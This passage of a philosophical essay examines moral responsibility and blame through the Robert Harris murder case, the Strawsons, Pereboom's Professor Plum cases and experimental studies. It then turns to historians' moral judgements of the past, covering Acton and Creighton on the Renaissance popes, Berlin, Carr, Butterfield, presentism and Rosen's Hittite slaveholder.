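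Pete Wilson, the governor of California, refused Harris clemency on the grounds that "Robert Harris the child had no choice," but "Robert Harris the man did have a choice" (Stars and Stripes, *Governor refuses to stop execution of California killer*, 1992). This distinction leaves out how the child became the man. If the boy had no choice about what made him vicious, Wilson needed to explain why that stopped mattering once Harris grew up.

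### What resentment responds to

P. F. Strawson called feelings like those Harris provokes "reactive attitudes". They include resentment, indignation, gratitude, guilt, forgiveness and some kinds of love, and they are natural human reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt gives you a reason to resent him. People feel resentment at injuries to themselves and indignation at injuries to others, such as Mayeski and Baker.

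Watson reads Strawson as holding that to regard people as responsible is to be ready to react to them with resentment or gratitude. Philosophers had usually assumed that we first decide whether a person is responsible and then react as a result. On this reading, no more basic belief has to justify these reactions. Individual reactions can still be mistaken, as when you resent a man for shoving you and then learn that somebody had pushed him.

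This is why Strawson thought that determinism gives us no reason to drop the reactive attitudes. He denied that it would make everyone either ignorant or abnormal. He also doubted that a theoretical belief could make us give up attitudes so deeply rooted in ordinary human relationships. And if we could choose whether to keep them, he said, it would be sensible to decide by asking whether life would be richer or poorer without them, which the truth of determinism would not settle.

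The argument from deep roots is a psychological claim. If true, it shows that we cannot stop blaming people, but not that we are right to blame them. Watson quotes an apparent exception, Albert Einstein, who said that disbelief in free will had made him more tolerant and kept him from taking himself and other people too seriously. But Einstein also called himself a lonely traveller who had never belonged wholeheartedly to his country, his friends or even his immediate family. Strawson would have expected this, since he thought people who give up the reactive attitudes become detached.

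The argument that resentment makes life richer also fails to show that offenders deserve to suffer. In a passage that Watson finds troubling, Strawson held that resenting an offender includes being prepared to see him suffer. If Harris's suffering needs a justification, the value that resentment has for everyone else seems an odd one. A responsibility sceptic can agree that life would be poorer without resentment and still say that nobody deserves to suffer for it. Strawson would answer that we can ask what someone deserves only from within the practice of holding people responsible, where the usual excuses and exemptions already settle the question. If so, they should also settle what Harris deserves.

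### Neither excuse nor exemption

Harris has no ordinary excuse. Nobody forced him, and he knew a pistol could kill. He also knew what other people would think. He lied to the boys to keep them calm, and afterwards he worried that someone had heard the shots. According to the California prison department's (CDCR) *Executed Inmate Summary*, he at first admitted the bank robbery but denied the kidnapping and the murders.

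An exemption looks more promising, because Strawson's list of exemptions includes people who were unlucky in their formative circumstances. But he did not explain why this kind of bad luck should exempt anyone. Watson explains other exemptions in the same spirit as Strawson. To resent someone is to demand reasonable regard from them, and it is pointless to make that demand of someone who cannot understand it, such as a small child. When a person behaves badly under great strain, the behaviour may not reflect what they are really like, so we may be making the demand of someone who would agree with it.

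Neither explanation fits Harris, who understood the demand and rejected it. The murders were also in character for him. From death row, he told a sister that he had had his chance, had chosen the road to hell and had nothing more to say.

The philosopher Lawrence Stern suggested that blaming people normally means believing that they share our moral principles or could come to share them. If so, blaming Harris is a mistake, since he could no longer be persuaded. But then anyone can escape blame by becoming wicked enough. Robert Wallace, who also writes about Strawson, counts this among the "two damning problems" for his theory. Watson avoids this problem by denying that people who blame someone have to hope for an answer. When Harris refuses to discuss what he did, he is rejecting the moral community, and this makes people angrier with him.

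But Harris may have failed to feel the force of moral reasons rather than rejected them. In *Moral ignorance and blameworthiness*, Mason (2015) notes that he claimed to know right from wrong, but she thinks he lacked something, perhaps an ability to understand how moral reasons bear on what to do. She discusses him alongside JoJo, Susan Wolf's fictional dictator's son, who is raised by his father to be cruel. Mason thinks people can be to blame for their bad will even when they do not know they are doing wrong, but that terrible formative circumstances can undermine this kind of blame.

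The evidence about Harris's abilities came out late and gradually. At the trial his lawyers tried to blame Daniel for the worst of the crimes and did not argue that Robert was incompetent. At sentencing, a psychiatrist testified that he had antisocial personality disorder, and Agule explains that the prosecutors introduced evidence about his mental condition to undermine his belated claim to regret the killings. Later his doctors offered evidence of brain damage, childhood head injuries and post-traumatic stress. They also diagnosed fetal alcohol syndrome, which, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), leaves people unable to learn from their mistakes or control some of their actions. One ruling in the case held that a mental disorder might make him less responsible and also show that he was dangerous, so such evidence can count both for and against a defendant.

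Wilson answered that Harris had been able to plan his crimes and conceal them. That shows he could work out how to get what he wanted and predict how others would react, but not that the thought of what he was doing to the boys could have stopped him. Fischer and Ravizza might exempt him on a different ground. They require that the process behind an action be the person's own, and they think people come to own it through an ordinary moral education, in which adults praise and blame them and they learn to see themselves as fair targets of both. Harris's parents gave him very little of this, but most other people had enough of it, so the exemption would not spread to everyone.

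### Why the childhood matters

But if damaged abilities were the whole explanation, Harris's childhood would matter only as evidence of the damage. Watson objects that readers can see Harris was incapable of friendship or sympathy as soon as they hear about the murders, yet they soften only when they learn about his childhood. This is awkward for compatibilists, who think responsibility depends on what a person is like when he acts, however he came to be that way.

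Incompatibilists say that the childhood changes our reaction by letting us see Harris as the inevitable product of circumstances he did not choose, whom we therefore cannot hold responsible. Watson doubts this explanation for two reasons. First, if it were right, readers would stop blaming Harris, but they are torn. Second, the story makes the murders seem unsurprising, but not inevitable. Barbara Harris remarked that only one of the nine children became a murderer, and she thought that most of the others managed fairly normal lives.

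Watson suggests instead that Harris's childhood makes us sympathise with him as a victim and ask how we would have turned out in his place. Someone who suspects that he too would have become vicious may feel less entitled to condemn Harris. He does not have to think that Harris was any less vicious, or that people should have treated Harris as harmless.

Agule develops the point about sympathy. A theory of responsibility should eventually give one verdict on Harris, even if the evidence is hard to sort out. But readers remain uncomfortable even when they are sure he was to blame. Agule attributes this discomfort to Harris deserving both blame and sympathy, which dispose us to treat him in conflicting ways. If so, pity is poor evidence that Harris, or any historical wrongdoer with a sad early life, was less responsible.

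Watson also worries that if a life history can rightly change our reactions, much of our blame is hasty, because we know hardly anyone's life history. This affects anyone who judges the dead, because nobody can interview Columbus's family as a reporter could interview Harris's brother and sisters. That is a reason for caution, though it would be strange to assume that a childhood like Harris's lies behind every recorded cruelty.

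The thought about luck also raises the issue of determinism again. If determinism is true, it seems that anyone with exactly Harris's genes, brain and upbringing would have done what he did, so only luck separates him from the rest of us. Watson replies that a person with Harris's genes would not have been me. There may be something in my make-up that would have saved me from becoming like him, and if it is essential to who I am, I do not have it by luck. This reply seems inadequate, because even if it makes no sense to say that I might have had his genes, I did nothing to earn a nature that could survive his childhood. Watson agrees that it would be absurd to take credit for that, but he sees no good reason to suppose that whatever makes a person admirable must itself be to that person's credit. Galen Strawson's main argument against moral responsibility depends on this kind of supposition.

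### The Basic Argument

Galen Strawson is P. F. Strawson's son, and he disagrees with his father about whether blame needs a deeper justification. He calls his case against responsibility the Basic Argument. In a simplified form, close to the one he gave in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), it runs as follows:

1. When people act for reasons, they do what they do because of the way they are: their character, values and motives.
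2. To be ultimately responsible for what they do, they must therefore be ultimately responsible for the way they are, at least in the respects that matter to the act.
3. To be ultimately responsible for the way they are, they must have chosen, consciously and deliberately, to be that way.
4. They could have made that choice only on the basis of values and preferences that they already had.
5. To be ultimately responsible for the choice, they must also be ultimately responsible for those earlier values and preferences, which requires a still earlier choice, and so on.
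6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices.
7. So nobody is ever ultimately responsible for what they do.

If Harris had decided at 15 to become a man without pity, we would want to know what sort of boy makes that decision, and the explanation would lead back to his father and the bamboo cane. Watson raises the same difficulty for libertarians, who may want to say that Harris must at some point have consented to what he became. If he consented knowingly, he was already corrupt. If he became cruel through carelessness, we are blaming him for a teenager's carelessness, which is a much smaller fault than two murders.

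None of the steps mentions determinism. Strawson says that it "makes no difference whether determinism is true or not", a line that Morris quotes.

A compatibilist can object that "ultimate" responsibility is more than anyone needs. Strawson explains it as the kind that would make it at least intelligible that eternal torment in hell could be just, and someone who resents being lied to may not care about hell. But sceptics can use a less extreme case. In one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an all-knowing judge considers how to treat people after death, when rewards and punishments can no longer do any good. If the judge has any reason to treat Harris even slightly worse than Mayeski, just because of what each of them did, then people can have basic desert. Many people who would reject eternal torment would probably say the judge has such a reason.

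Compatibilists more often attack step 2. They ask why people must be responsible for their character before they can be responsible for what they do with it. A chess player wins by her own skill even if she owes it to a good memory and a patient uncle, and we do not take back her prize when we learn this. The sceptic can answer that she deserves the prize because the rules award it to whoever wins, whereas basic desert is supposed to hold without any rules. This reply is fair, but it shows only that the chess player is not a clear example of basic desert, not that basic desert requires people to have made themselves. Step 2 has to be convincing on its own, and many people find it so, particularly when they think about Harris.

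The compatibilist can add that step 3 requires something no conceivable being could do. That impossibility may lead us to suspect that the requirement was never part of what we meant by responsibility. But an idea can be both common and incoherent, so this suspicion does not show that step 3 is false.

### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

Derk Pereboom starts his argument with a case in which most people agree that the wrongdoer is not responsible, then removes the strange features one at a time. He does not claim that people would have to create themselves to be responsible. The wrongdoer, Professor Plum, decides to kill White for his own advantage. The *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* quotes all four cases from Pereboom's 2014 book.

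In Case 1, neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that this will lead him to decide to murder her. If they had not pressed it, he would not have killed her.

In Case 2, the neuroscientists act only once, at the beginning of Plum's life. They program him to reason selfishly much of the time, intending this to lead to the murder many years later. Otherwise he is like any other human being.

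In Case 3, Plum's community, rather than neuroscientists, caused him to reason in the same selfish way. It finished training him before he was old enough to resist or change the training.

In Case 4, Plum has a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true. The past and the laws of nature cause him to reason in the same selfish way, and he decides to kill White.

Pereboom designs Plum to meet the leading compatibilist conditions in every case. Selfishness is in character for him. His desire to kill White is not irresistible, and he is content to have it. His thinking responds to reasons, since he would have spared White if he had expected worse consequences for himself. He can also act morally, and usually does when he has little to gain by acting badly.

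Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in Case 1. It would be arbitrary to say that he becomes responsible in Case 2 merely because the neuroscientists did their work decades earlier. If Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists gave him his character, Pereboom sees no reason to hold him responsible when his community or ordinary causes gave it to him. He argues that the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision. If so, no determined agent is responsible in the sense that involves basic desert.

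### How compatibilists reply

Some compatibilists look for a difference between two neighbouring cases, which the philosopher Michael McKenna calls the soft-line reply. The obvious candidate is that in Cases 1 and 2 someone intends the murder and uses Plum to commit it. Pereboom answers that we can replace the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by chance, and Plum still seems not to be responsible. Another candidate is that the button in Case 1 interrupts Plum's normal thinking, so the selfish reasoning is not really his own. This seems plausible to the extent that the button changes him, but less so once Pereboom specifies that Plum often reasons this way anyway. Even if it works for Case 1, it doesn't obviously work for Case 2, where Plum has always been this way.

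A defender of a theory like Fischer and Ravizza's can say that Plum never came to own his way of reasoning in the right way. But if the missing element is an ordinary moral education, Pereboom can describe a programmed Plum who had one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that soft-line replies risk picking out a feature that the existing examples happen to lack and the next one will include.

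McKenna prefers a hard-line reply. He agrees that the four cases are alike in the ways that matter, but he reasons from Case 4 back to Case 1. In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary murderer in a deterministic world. Unless we have already accepted incompatibilism, it is not clear that he lacks responsibility, so it is not clear in Case 1 either. Bolder compatibilists say outright that the manipulated Plum is to blame, because he understood what he was doing, wanted to do it and could have responded to a good reason to stop. They also blame the neuroscientists.

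Many people find this hard to believe, and Pereboom also objects to McKenna's starting point. Someone who is unsure about Case 4 may have concluded that the question has no clear answer, in which case he will carry his doubt back through the other cases. Or he may still be looking for something that would settle it. Pereboom thinks the second attitude is the reasonable one, and that a person who holds it should let Case 1 influence him. But McKenna can reply that an open-minded person should also let Case 4 influence his view of Case 1. Pereboom shows that McKenna isn't entitled to ignore the manipulation, but not that our reaction to neuroscientists is more trustworthy than our reaction to an ordinary murderer.

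The two sides can agree on every fact about Plum. He knew what he was doing, would have stopped for a strong enough reason, and did not choose the causes that gave him his priorities. Incompatibilists hold that a person cannot deserve blame for an act if its whole history traces back to factors beyond his control. Compatibilists hold that this history matters only if it left him without the abilities that responsible people use when they act. More information about brains or upbringing could show which abilities a particular person had, but it would not settle which side is right.

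Harris is most like Plum in Pereboom's Case 3, with his family and the youth prisons in place of the community. But Pereboom stipulates that training determined Plum's decision, and nobody knows whether anything determined Harris's. Pereboom also stipulates that Plum's moral abilities were intact, and Harris's may not have been. If abuse and brain damage left Harris unable to respond to moral reasons, compatibilists can also exempt him from blame. If they caused him to ignore reasons he could have responded to, his plea is the general one that his actions were caused.

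### Experiments on determinism and blame

Both sides rely on what people find obvious, which psychologists and philosophers have tested. In 2007 Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described two universes to undergraduates at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including human decisions. In Universe B, they cause everything except human decisions. Most participants thought our universe is more like B.

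Some participants then answered the abstract question of whether people in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for what they do. About 86 per cent said no. Others read about Bill, a man in Universe A who falls for his secretary and burns down his house to kill his wife and three children. About 72 per cent of these participants said Bill was fully morally responsible.

Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger at Bill was distorting people's judgement. In a further experiment, 64 per cent held a rapist in Universe A fully responsible, but only 23 per cent said the same of a tax cheat. The experiment involved only a few dozen students. When Adam Feltz and Florian Cova pooled the available studies in 2014, they found that emotion made only a small difference to judgements of responsibility. So the gap between answers to the abstract question and to the story about Bill probably needs another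 explanation.

People may be misunderstanding determinism. Dylan Murray and Eddy Nahmias reported in 2014 that many participants who denied responsibility in stories like these also agreed that the characters' decisions made no difference to what they did. That is fatalism, the mistake behind the Lazy Argument, and determinism does not imply it. Answers based on this confusion give incompatibilists little support, but it may not explain every denial of responsibility.

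In 2017, Michael Gill and Stephanie Cerce published the experiments closest to the Harris case. They gave some participants a life history explaining how a wrongdoer had developed his bad character. They asked about two kinds of freedom: freedom of action, which is the ability to control what one does at the time, and control of self-formation, which is having been the true source of one's own values. The life histories lowered blame by lowering participants' estimates of the wrongdoer's control over self-formation, but they did not change estimates of his freedom of action.

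These participants reasoned much as Galen Strawson does in step 2. They could accept Governor Wilson's claim that the man had a choice and still blame him less because of what had formed him. This is a problem for compatibilists who say that only philosophers care whether people made themselves, but less of a problem for those who say that ordinary people care about it and are mistaken. The participants only reduced their blame, though, whereas if the Basic Argument is sound, nobody deserves any blame. Agule's point about sympathy also applies here. Participants who felt sorry for the wrongdoer may have become reluctant to blame him and only then looked for a reason, and a correlation between two sets of answers can't easily rule this out.

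Azim Shariff and colleagues tested whether doubts about free will in general make people less punitive. In a survey published in 2014, people with weaker belief in free will supported retribution less, but supported punishment that protects society just as much. In an experiment, a few dozen students read either a passage arguing against free will or a neutral one, and then recommended a prison sentence for a man who had beaten someone to death. Those who read the argument against free will recommended about five years, compared with about ten for those who read the neutral passage. Students who took a neuroscience course also became less retributive.

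Later studies cast doubt on this effect. In 2017 Andrew Monroe, Garrett Brady and Bertram Malle tried several ways of weakening participants' belief in free will and found no change in how much the participants blamed people. Participants did assign less blame when a particular wrongdoer was described as less able to choose. Oliver Genschow and colleagues then combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Arguments against free will slightly weakened people's belief in it, by 0.29 of a standard deviation. After correcting for small samples and for journals' tendency to publish positive results, Genschow's team found little evidence that the arguments also changed how people behaved or judged others.

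On this evidence, facts about a particular person change how much people blame him, while general theories about causation change it very little. This fits P. F. Strawson's view. But he also thought that we are right to ignore the theories, and the experiments cannot confirm that, because people may go on blaming out of habit after they have lost their reason for it.

Surveys can show that a philosopher is wrong to claim that everyone shares his intuition. They can also give us grounds to discount an intuition, for example by showing that it depends on confusing determinism with fatalism. They cannot show whether the remaining intuitions are true. A survey of Genoese merchants in 1490 might have found a large majority in favour of slavery, but slavery would still have been wrong. Similarly, when people blame a murderer less after learning his life history, they may have noticed something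 that reduces what he deserves, or they may only find it harder to be angry with someone they pity. To decide which, we would need to know whether a person can deserve blame for acting on a character he did not form.

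## The Renaissance popes and the historian's right to condemn

Unlike California in the case of Robert Harris, nobody has to decide what to do with a dead pope, and historians have long disagreed about whether they should condemn one at all. The best-known quarrel on the subject was in April 1887, between Lord Acton, a Catholic historian of liberty, and Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman who taught church history at Cambridge. Creighton had just published two volumes of a history of the papacy, and Acton had reviewed them for a journal that Creighton edited. Their letters, the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, contain Acton's remark that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely".

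### One standard for everyone

Acton's main charge was against popes who lived before the Renaissance. These popes, starting with Innocent III at the beginning of the thirteenth century and continuing into the early fifteenth, built a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and laws. Acton could not understand how Creighton could call such a papacy tolerant and enlightened. Among the Renaissance popes, Acton singled out Sixtus IV, who in 1478 authorised the Spanish Inquisition for Ferdinand and Isabella, later Columbus's patrons. Acton wrote that whoever authorises a crime shares the guilt of the person who commits it.

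This was partly a dispute about facts, since a historian who leaves out the torture chamber has made a mistake, whatever he thinks about blame. But Creighton had also written that we should not look down on people in authority from a position of moral superiority, and Acton could not tell whether Creighton was excusing them because of their rank, their success or the time they lived in.

Acton accepted a person's era as an excuse only if the person "lived before Columbus, before Copernicus" and could not know right from wrong. He thought this excuse could hardly apply in the middle of Christendom around 1500, because Christians had had their moral code from the beginning. By that standard, Columbus's era does not excuse him either. Acton also thought that any presumption should go against the powerful, because historians have to hold to account the people whom courts cannot reach.

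Acton argued for a single standard by comparing the moral code to a currency. If historians debase it for a man's genius or rank, they have no reason not to debase it for his party or religion, and their histories end up favouring whoever has the most admirers. Acton tested Creighton with the case of Charles Borromeo, a sixteenth-century cardinal and saint. An Italian government had put a price on the heads of some fugitives, presumably Protestants, and according to Acton, Borromeo wrote to say that the pope was growing impatient for news of a killing. Acton asked what a historian should call such a man, when thousands of devout people would be hurt to hear him called an assassin.

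This is a good argument against favouritism, but accepting a valid excuse isn't favouritism. A criminal court applies the same law to everybody and still acquits a man who had no way of knowing that the gun he fired was loaded. So historians can apply the same standard of wrongness to every century and still ask whether each wrongdoer is to blame.

Acton answered that the popes did know, because moral insight has changed little over the centuries. But some of the maxims he enclosed with his letter weaken this answer. In them he wrote that the notion of conscience was hardly older than 1700, and that goodness had usually depended on support from authority and surroundings. If so, an inquisitor whose teachers, rulers and church all approved of persecution lacked the help that good people have usually had. Acton should have taken this argument seriously, since as a young man, according to The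 Victorian Web, he had explained away Catholic persecution as a historical necessity.

### Creighton's allowances

Creighton accepted Acton's principles but wanted to admit degrees of guilt. He argued that medieval people believed heresy threatened society, just as the English who once hanged people for stealing sheep believed the crime called for it. In his view, those who conscientiously punished heresy made an intellectual mistake, which is not necessarily a moral crime. He also thought that doing wrong for an institution is not quite the same as doing wrong for oneself, partly because it troubles the wrongdoer's conscience less.

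The point about conscience explains how officials can do terrible things calmly, but they may still be guilty. The comparison with sheep stealing is better, but it doesn't separate the mostly factual belief that heresy will destroy a society from the moral belief that torturing people to prevent this is permissible. Someone could be wrong about the first and still have no excuse for the second.

Sixtus is a poor example of either mistake. Creighton first described Sixtus's approval of the Spanish Inquisition as official routine, but conceded in the same letter, "I think he knew better." The record supports this. Sixtus complained in a bull of April 1482 that inquisitors in Aragon acted out of greed and imprisoned people on the word of their enemies. He backed down when Ferdinand objected.

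Acton and Creighton both believed that power corrupts, but they drew opposite conclusions. Acton took it as a reason to expect guilt, while Creighton pitied rulers as "men like myself, sorely tempted by the possession of power". Neither conclusion follows from the causal claim alone. If power tends to corrupt, a given pope is more likely to have done something terrible, but we would still not know how far he was to blame for it.

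### Berlin's "Historical Inevitability"

Liberty Fund's *Acton on Moral Judgements in History* contrasts Acton with sympathetic writers, who excuse everything by the moral atmosphere of the age, and with "scientific" historians, who look for causes and never pass judgment. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin attacked the scientific attitude in a 1953 lecture, which he published the next year as *Historical Inevitability*. According to Wolfson College, Oxford, he delivered the lecture under the title "History as an Alibi".

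Some of the historians Berlin had in mind explained events by vast impersonal forces, such as class or the spirit of the age, and treated individuals as the tools of those forces. He thought that most such forces were myths. But a historian can believe in determinism without believing in any of them, and Berlin's argument about determinism goes roughly like this:

1. When we blame people in the ordinary sense, we assume that they could have chosen differently. It is not enough that they would have acted differently if they had chosen to.
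2. If determinism is true, nobody could ever have chosen differently.
3. So if determinism is true, ordinary praise and blame rest on a false assumption, and condemning a tyrant makes no more sense than condemning an earthquake.
4. Our language, including the language in which historians write, is full of words that carry this assumption.
5. So anyone who seriously believed in determinism would have to change how they think and talk about people, and not just stop delivering verdicts.

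Berlin thought this change would be so deep that we can hardly imagine it. He claimed that nobody thinks or speaks as though determinism were true, and that historians who profess it while calling one king treacherous and another heroic have not noticed what they are committed to. He did not offer this as proof that people have free will, and wrote, "I do not here wish to say that determinism is necessarily false."

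If determinism would make blame senseless, a reader who is sure that Sixtus deserves blame may infer that determinism is false, while a reader who is sure of determinism may infer that Sixtus deserves none. Berlin gives no reason to prefer either inference. The way we talk is weak evidence, since we still say that the sun rises even though we know that the earth turns.

Even if his first three steps are sound, the last two claim too much. "Cruel" describes what a man was like, and as Watson observed about Harris, learning how someone became cruel does not contradict the judgement that he was. A historian who came to believe in determinism could still call inquisitors cruel and Sixtus weak. He would have to stop saying that they deserved to suffer and, if the argument from "ought implies can" is sound, that they ought to have acted otherwise. That would be a serious loss, but he could keep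 most of the language of a history book.

### Explaining without excusing

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel replied to Berlin in "Determinism in History" (1960). He argued that we decide whether people are responsible from evidence of their abilities, such as the ability to deliberate and control their conduct. Discovering what caused those abilities does not show that the person lacked them. If a historian finds that Sixtus gave way because he wanted Ferdinand's friendship, this explains what he did without showing that he was incapable of refusing. Evidence that Sixtus was delirious when he signed would count against his responsibility.

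In 1969 Berlin still rejected this kind of compatibilism, calling it, in William James's phrase, a "quagmire of evasion", because it avoids the question of whether the person could have *chosen* differently. Nagel does not settle that question, but he is right, as Morse was, to distinguish causes from excuses. If every cause were an excuse, historians would have to excuse everyone whose actions they could explain.

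E. H. Carr, a historian of Soviet Russia, reviewed Berlin's lecture anonymously in 1954 and answered it at length in *What Is History?* (1961). Carr held that the study of history is a study of causes. He imagines an acquaintance named Smith, usually friendly, who one day greets you with a torrent of abuse. You would assume that something had caused it, perhaps trouble with his wife, rather than admire it as a display of free will. Yet in ordinary life you still treat people like Smith as responsible. Carr says that all actions are both free and determined, depending on the point of view.

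Carr describes what people do, but he does not say which point of view is right for deciding what Smith deserves. He adds that normal adults are morally responsible for their own personality, a claim that faces Galen Strawson's regress argument.

Carr's suggestion about what historians should judge is more useful. He would have them condemn slavery but not individual slave-owners. He warned that denouncing Hitler's personal wickedness could excuse the rest of German society. That is a fair warning, but condemning only "the Inquisition" likewise excuses Sixtus, though the institution could not have begun its work in Spain without his signature. Responsibility sceptics should still welcome Carr's suggestion, because nobody thinks an institution deserves to suffer.

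### By whose standard

A historian needs a standard to condemn an institution, and Carr denied that any standard exists outside history. He compared words like "liberty" and "justice" to the printed part of a cheque, which is worthless until someone fills in the rest. Someone has to specify how much liberty and for whom, and people in each age do so differently. Carr preferred historians to call things "progressive" or "reactionary" instead of good or bad.

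Almost every historian of Britain, he says, describes the misery of the early factories and still treats industrialisation as a great achievement, and he intended to write about Stalin's collectivisation of the peasants in the same way. William Prescott, a nineteenth-century Boston historian, had defended the Spanish conquerors of Mexico along similar lines. American Heritage's *Should The Historian Make Moral Judgments?* recounts that he asked readers to take the viewpoint of the sixteenth century, but also suggested that the destruction of the Aztec empire was one of the losses that progress required. The preacher Theodore Parker answered that explaining a crime does not justify it.

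Prescott's two pleas conflict. In the first, he asks us to judge the conquerors by what they could have known, and in the second, by results that none of them lived to see. Carr at least stated the objection to the second plea himself, which is that the people who are harmed by progress are rarely the ones who benefit from it.

Berlin (1962), in *Mr Carr's Big Battalions*, complained that Carr defined progress as movement towards goals that we can recognise only once we have reached them. On that view whatever happens is right, and the historian's job is to "pick the winners". The same complaint applies to Creighton, who told another friend that he preferred to let the course of events pronounce the verdict on men and systems. But plenty of people who behaved atrociously have succeeded.

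Carr is right that every moral standard has a history, but one standard can still be better than another, just as a judge's verdict can have worth even though his upbringing helped to cause it. A review in The Spectator (1955) pointed out a difficulty for Berlin, who wanted historians to make moral judgements but rejected every belief in a purpose to human life that might support those judgements.

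Geoffrey Scarre's *Judging the Past* (2023) offers a basis for judgement that does not depend on a cosmic purpose. Scarre argues that people of the past shared our basic instincts, aversions and desires, and combines this with Kant's idea that every human being has equal worth. He concludes that we can imagine their lives well enough to judge them fairly, provided we attend to their circumstances. The shared aversions are good grounds for saying that burning hurt the heretic and that the people who lit the fire knew it. They are weaker grounds for blame, because a persecutor may have known exactly how much his victim suffered and still have believed, like everyone he respected, that God required it.

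### Butterfield and the charge of presentism

Herbert Butterfield, another Cambridge historian, criticised historians who sort the dead into friends and enemies of progress in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), with Acton as a leading example. In an essay of 1951, he argued that moral judgements of persons have no place in historical inquiry. He thought historians can't see far enough into anyone's mind to know what that person struggled against. A devout Methodist, he also thought that sinners who condemn other sinners soon become self-righteous. He did not want historians to hide atrocities, and he thought a detailed account of a massacre would affect readers more than any denunciation.

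Butterfield's point about other minds is a strong reason to be cautious about how much blame a person deserves. But historians who cannot see into Sixtus's mind cannot acquit him either, and Creighton's plea that the popes "knew not what they did" is also a claim about their minds. Butterfield's argument also doesn't count against saying that the persecution was wrong, because to judge that we mainly need to know what the persecutors did.

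Historians also probably can't write the detailed account without judging, because a word like "massacre" is already a moral one. Bret Devereaux, a historian of the ancient world, gives an example in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, June 23, 2023 (On Historical Judgement)* (2023). Johann Gustav Droysen and William Tarn were upper-class subjects of imperial monarchies, and they greatly admired Alexander the Great's imperial monarchy. They did not state their values, because their readers shared them. Devereaux thinks historians should lay out the facts as impartially as they can, then judge, and say which standard they are using.

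People who object to such judgements often call them "presentism", which means reading the past through the concerns of the present. In 2022 James Sweet, then president of the American Historical Association, published a column accusing his profession of presentism. His colleagues responded with an outcry, and he apologised within days.

The word covers several complaints. It is an error to credit a medieval pope with modern ideas about religious freedom and then accuse him of betraying them. It is not an error to study the Inquisition because we worry about persecution today, as long as the worry does not determine how we read the documents. Critics of Columbus usually face a third complaint, that they apply moral standards his contemporaries did not hold. This does not undermine the claim that selling people was wrong, unless an act becomes permissible when enough people approve of it.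 It may be an objection to blaming the people who did it, and philosophers such as Bernard Williams and Miranda Fricker have argued that distance in time limits blame.

The demand to judge conquerors only by the standards of their time is sometimes insincere. In Devereaux's experience, most people who insist on it turn out to approve of conquest. They may also dislike the judgments that result from those standards. Devereaux points out that the Roman dictator Sulla had a terrible reputation among Romans.

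A post on the blog Crooked Timber defends presentism and rightly rejects a popular reply, that we should suspend judgement on slave-owners because a mostly vegan humanity may one day condemn us in the same way. The future vegans' disapproval does not matter much unless they are correct, in which case we are doing something wrong and should stop. The reply has some force against blaming slave-owners, because someone who hopes that posterity will make allowances for him should be ready to make them for others. But this reason for leniency has no bearing on whether slavery was wrong.

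### What blaming the dead is for

Near the end of his letter, Creighton asked whether hanging every statesman in Europe would "mend matters". Blaming the dead seems even less likely to do good. Blame can lead a living person to explain, apologise or change their behaviour, but Sixtus died in 1484 and can do none of these. Acton himself wrote that history provides neither compensation for suffering nor penalties for wrong. Any benefit from blaming Sixtus must therefore go to people living now or in the future.

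One possible benefit is deterrence. The Roman historian Tacitus, whom American Heritage quotes, hoped that the condemnation of posterity would deter bad conduct, and Acton wanted historians to hold to account the rulers whom courts could not reach. A responsibility sceptic can accept this purpose, because a warning can be useful even if nobody deserves anything. But there is little evidence that rulers restrain themselves for fear of historians, and those who are sure that God is on their side probably expect historians to praise them. A false story about a wicked pope would also frighten later popes just as well as a true one, so the sceptic needs a separate commitment to telling the truth, which is easy enough to justify by the harm that false histories do.

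The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi's 2001 account of resentment suggests another purpose. She argued that until a wrong is disowned, the claim that it is acceptable to treat the victim that way still stands, and resentment is a protest against this claim. The claim can persist after the wrongdoer dies, especially if people still honour him for what he did. This explains why the descendants of persecuted people may care about a verdict on someone five centuries dead. The protest does not obviously require desert, because the protesters can reject the claim by saying publicly that the treatment was wrong, without wishing any harm on the man.

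According to Devereaux, people who ask a historian about Alexander usually want to know whether they should admire him, and an answer that covers only what the Macedonians thought doesn't help them. Scarre ends his book with a related question, the ethics of commemoration. Scepticism makes surprisingly little difference to these questions. If nobody deserves blame, then nobody deserves praise, so a statue cannot be a reward its subject has earned. But it can still present someone as an example, and a city can decide that a slaver is a bad example without first settling whether he had free will.

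Judging institutions may do more practical good than any of this, because institutions can outlive their officials and answer for what those officials did. In March 2000 Pope John Paul II publicly asked God's forgiveness for sins of Catholics, including the use of violence in the service of truth. Although he could not repent on Sixtus's behalf, he could commit the church to a different view of what Sixtus had allowed. This comes close to the calmer kind of blame that Pereboom thinks sceptics can keep.

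Sceptics must give up part of what Acton wanted. He wrote that he would hang the great criminals of history "higher than Haman", for reasons of "quite obvious justice" as well as for the sake of historical science. Since no one can hang them, the most he could do was ruin their reputations. If he would have approved of that even when it warned and comforted nobody, he was relying on basic desert.

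## The ancient slaveholder and the ignorance of a whole society

Sixtus IV put his objections to the Inquisition in writing, so he could hardly have claimed that he saw nothing wrong with it. To test whether moral ignorance excuses anyone, philosophers prefer a wrongdoer whose views nobody ever challenged. Gideon Rosen's example in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) is an ordinary lord among the Hittites, who ruled much of what is now Turkey in the second millennium BC.

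The lord buys and sells debtors and prisoners of war. He makes them work without pay and splits up families when it suits him. He knows that his slaves are human beings like himself and that slavery is terrible to endure, but he thinks of it as a misfortune, like illness. Neither he nor anyone he knows has ever wondered whether it is wrong to own people. In an earlier version of the case, from *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen 1999), the lord is a Sumerian, and Rosen says it would have taken a "moral genius" to recognize that a practice everybody accepted was wrong. Rosen is sure that the slaveholding was wrong, but he doubts that we should blame the lord for it.

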